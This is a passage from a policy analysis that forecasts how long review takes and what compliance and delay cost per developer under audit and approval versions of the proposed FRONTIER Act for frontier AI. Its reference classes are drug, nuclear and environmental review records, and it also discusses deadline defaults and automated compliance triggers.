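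This scaling assumes that short reviews run late by the same proportion as long ones, which may be too optimistic. A request for three more weeks of tests adds 7% to a 10-month review but 47% to a 45-day one. A forecaster who gave no weight to the 45-day plan would use the classes' own durations, about 10 months for a drug and 42 months for an environmental review. Even if the review took 10 months, a developer would have three newer models ready before the office approved the first.

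### Yearly compliance cost

For the audit design, the forecast assumes that one developer pays for:

- 10 full-time IVO staff at $525,000 each, allowing for private-sector pay and profit: $5.25 million
- 10 extra staff of its own: $3.5 million
- one new human baseline built from 27-hour tasks: $1.2 million
- the yearly audit, computing and the registration fee: $1 million.

The total is about $11 million. Scaling it by the largest errors in comparable records gives a rough range of $3 million to $43 million. Monitoring cost Ontario's metal mines 29% of what regulators had predicted, while the NRC's charges for reviewing reactor designs rose by a factor of up to 3.9 between designs.

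Requiring approval adds the cost of four applications a year. FDA staff spend about $900,000 worth of time on an application for a new kind of drug. But Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the main cost of an approval system comes from the tests done before the agency's decision. If a developer spends twice as much as the agency, each application costs $2.7 million, and the year's total rises to about $22 million. The same ratios give an interval of $6 million to $85 million.

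Any developer in the Act's top tier can afford this, because the tier only includes developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year. The median audit cost is 0.3% of that annual figure, and the top of the approval range is 2.6%.

### Yearly cost of delay

The cost of delay is:

yearly cost = releases × months of delay per release × $40 million

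Under the audit design, a developer might still hold back a model to avoid a bad report, or receive an emergency order. The forecast assumes a two-week hold for one release in ten and a 45-day order for one in 50. The one-in-50 rate is double that in the earlier illustration because the government intervened twice in the summer of 2026. The forecast does not raise it further because the Act would make its own emergency procedure the only way for the executive branch to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so a court could strike down an export-control order issued over such a risk.

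A developer with four releases in the year has a 60% chance of no delay, so the median cost is zero. The mean is $12 million, and the interval runs from zero to $37 million, the cost of two holds.

Under the approval design, 30 days of each review overlap with launch preparations, so the median delay is 30 days, with an interval of 6 to 130. If all four releases are delayed equally, the median cost is $160 million a year, with an interval of $32 million to $690 million. Weighting the low, middle and high values by 30%, 40% and 30%, a common shortcut for estimating the mean, gives a mean delay of 53 days and a mean cost of about $283 million a year.

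| Quantity | Audit design | Approval design |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment to first licensed assessor | 33 months (18–60) | 37 months (20–70) |
| Elapsed time per model | 60 days (42–180), during sales | 90 days (66–190), before release |
| Yearly compliance cost per developer | $11 million ($3–43 million) | $22 million ($6–85 million) |
| Yearly cost of delay per developer | $0 ($0–37 million) | $160 million ($32–690 million) |

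The invented $40 million matters greatly. A developer that gained $400 million a month from each release would lose ten times as much.

Changing the reference class changes the approval forecast almost as much. For a typical review, the yearly cost of delay is $260 million at the pace of environmental review, $80 million at the pace of drug review and $32 million at the pace of the recent reactor reviews. Using the mean instead raises the first two figures to $380 million and $240 million and leaves the third unchanged. The reactor figure deserves the least weight because it comes from only six selected reviews.

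### What happens on day 46

The three regimes have had very different results with deadlines:

| Regime | Deadline | Result | If the agency is not ready to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | Two years | 41% finished in time in 2024, the same share as in 2022, before the deadline existed | It extends the deadline |
| Drug review | 10 months for a standard application | 96% decided on time, but about 68% approved in the first cycle | It refuses and invites a new application |
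| Reactor permits | 18 months | Two of three recent commercial permits issued within 18 months of acceptance | The applicant keeps waiting |

The FDA has the best record of meeting its deadlines, but fees fund its reviewers and it can meet a deadline by refusing an application. None of the three regimes lets an applicant proceed simply because the agency missed its deadline. The United States allowed this for drugs until 1962, and several AI proposals would allow it for models.

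Automatic release limits the delay but can leave models unchecked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem with a proposed framework that requires a CAISI evaluation but lets developers release if CAISI does not finish in time. If CAISI had too few staff to keep up, models could be released without a completed evaluation.

Suppose five developers submit 20 models a year, and the office can properly review 12. The law's default then determines who bears the shortage:

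- With automatic release, eight models a year go on sale without a full review. No developer loses more than 15 days per release after the overlap with launch preparations, or $80 million a year.
- With extensions, eight applications are waiting at the end of the first year, and a new applicant has to wait eight months for its turn. After two years, the wait is 16 months.
- With refusals, the office can meet every deadline, but if developers resubmit all eight refused applications, it faces 28 applications the following year.

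Hiring two-thirds more reviewers would remove the shortage under all three. The wait therefore depends more on the default and the number of reviewers than on the 45-day deadline, so a forecaster who knows only the deadline cannot tell whether a bill will cause a long wait.

Defaults also change how applicants and the office behave. If a developer can release a model when the office hasn't decided by the deadline, the developer gains by answering questions slowly, so the law would need to start the review period only once the application is complete. If the office gets an extension on late cases, it has less reason to hurry.

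### Do the comparisons fit AI?

The applicants would be few and rich. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance. Having so few applicants makes approval easier to run. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval systems may depend partly on an industry having few firms, because the regulator can then see who is developing and testing what. Drug companies behave well towards the FDA because they will need its approval for future products. AI developers would have the same incentive, since they would need approval several times a year.

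Forecasting is harder with only a few firms because they produce few cases. One developer that keeps changing its design could account for a fifth of the record, and errors are unlikely to cancel out. A rich developer can also bear compliance costs more easily, but it loses more money for each day of delay.

Frequent releases are a better reason to doubt the drug comparison. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, acknowledges that developers release frontier models months apart, while the FDA can take years. Carpenter and Ezell also list a clearly identifiable product among the conditions that make approval workable. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer may change an AI model's training, tools or safeguards after release, and someone has to decide which changes create a new product.

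Under the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new risk assessment. Examples include releasing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and allowing customers to fine-tune it. If officials interpreted the term broadly enough to require an application every two weeks, the approval design would need 26 applications a year instead of four, which would cost $70 million at $2.7 million each. This definition could change the forecast more than any error in hourly wages.

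AI is harder to review than drugs because it has no settled safety standard. Regulators know to look for liver damage in a drug trial and have statistical models for estimating its likelihood. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI involves *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the possible harms. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that requiring safety tests before release is unlikely to be effective because the risks are broad, models have many uses, and the technology changes quickly.

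This is a strong objection to relying on the tests, but it does not show that reviews must be slow, because a shallow test can finish on time. The FRONTIER Act would require more than a shallow test, since IVOs would have to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Without an agreed way to measure either, assessors could keep asking for more evidence, as the NRC did with reactor designs. That is a good reason to keep the upper end of the approval interval well above 45 days.

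AI models also have no construction site, which removes some of the causes of the longest environmental and nuclear reviews. Nobody has to study local wildlife or redo an analysis after moving a reactor by 66 feet. But a construction stage also gives a regulator a second chance to settle open questions before a reactor runs. Koonin notes that people can copy a model's weights in seconds, so a developer that publishes them cannot take them back.

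Models that stay on the developer's own servers can have a similar second stage. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. A limited release that earned a quarter of the usual profit would reduce the cost of delay by a quarter. It would also let testers learn from real use. Koonin's wider argument that no country can verify what others are developing is relevant to whether a US law would reduce global risk, but has little bearing on how long a US office would take to review an American company's application.

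### Rules that wait for automation

Another objection to using old records is that AI may do much of the compliance work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a January working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future systems to run safety evaluations, write transparency reports, watch for incidents and correspond with regulators. They propose *automatability triggers*, clauses under which a rule takes effect only once AI can cheaply do most of the work it requires. Frazier generally favours less regulation of AI than O'Keefe does, and they intend the proposal to appeal to both sides.

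Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without authorisation. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and could greatly help someone without advanced training in synthetic biology to engineer a pathogen. Deciding which models meet that test currently takes expensive human experts. The law would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could make the decision, with these properties:

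- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones.
- Every covered firm can buy it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

All the numbers are placeholders that legislators could change. The trigger caps the cost for every firm, whereas a revenue threshold only exempts small ones. Software companies would also know from the trigger that there will be a market for such tools. Legislators could go further and require less frequent inspections for firms that use an approved tool properly.

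The error limits would be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, a tester would have to run it on about 300 of them without a miss, and that many independent examples probably do not exist. Even if a tool met both limits, about half of its warnings could be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, it would flag about 10 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones.

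O'Keefe and Frazier recognise several other limits. A trigger could bring a law into force too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools to detect them. Officials may struggle to measure how much a tool would save a real firm. Someone could misuse an automated pathogen test by training a model to score highly on it. AI cannot shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as a required six-month wait before a developer distributes a model's weights.

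*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes what fully automated compliance would require. One program, the Inspector, would continually check whether an AI system complies with the law, and another, the Mechanic, would repair any faults it found. The Inspector needs complete, current information about the system, some of which comes from outside suppliers. Verifying that information without direct access to it remains an open problem. An auditor would face the same difficulty if a developer controlled everything the auditor's software could access.

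Automation would therefore affect the costs of the two designs very differently. Suppose AI cut compliance costs by 80%. The median would fall from $11 million to about $2 million under the audit design, and from $22 million to about $4 million under the approval design. But the approval design also has a median delay cost of $160 million, which brings the sum to $182 million, and automating compliance would reduce that by only 10%. Automation could save much more by helping the office decide within the 30 days of launch preparations, provided the law treats 45 days as a maximum rather than a fixed wait.

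A trigger would also make the start date harder to forecast. The Secretary would have no deadline for finding that a suitable tool exists, so the law could take effect soon after enactment or never.

### Growing paperwork or small costs

Expectations about audit costs differ widely. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. O'Keefe and Frazier use environmental review to show how burdensome regulation can become, citing GAO's figure of 1,675 days for an average impact statement. They do not predict the same for AI audits. The argument for expecting similar growth is that NEPA's original requirement was short but led to impact statements hundreds of pages long.

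On the other side, The Future Society put the cost of evaluation and documentation at about 1% or less of the investment in a model. O'Keefe and Frazier describe an argument by the law professor Paul Ohm that AI will bring the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. They agree that AI will lower the cost but expect more of it to remain than Ohm does.

If paperwork grew by 15% a year, it would quadruple in ten years. Under the audit design, the yearly compliance cost would rise from $11 million to $44 million, still only 1.3% of the $3.3 billion that the smallest top-tier developer spends. Under the approval design, a review that took four times as long would last 240 days, and the yearly cost of delay would rise from $160 million to $1.1 billion. The two sides therefore disagree most about whether extra work can delay a release.

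The FRONTIER Act has some protection against the kind of growth seen in environmental reviews. It makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they assess, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so an IVO has less reason than a federal agency to write long reports for a judge. But an IVO can lose its licence for missing a problem and faces no comparable penalty for asking for too much evidence, so its requests could still grow.

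An audit can also become an approval in practice. The Center for American Progress says the clearance of GPT-5.6 formalised government approval of public releases, even though the executive order set up a voluntary system. If officials came to expect a favourable IVO report before each launch, developers would face much of the approval design's delay without its 45-day deadline.
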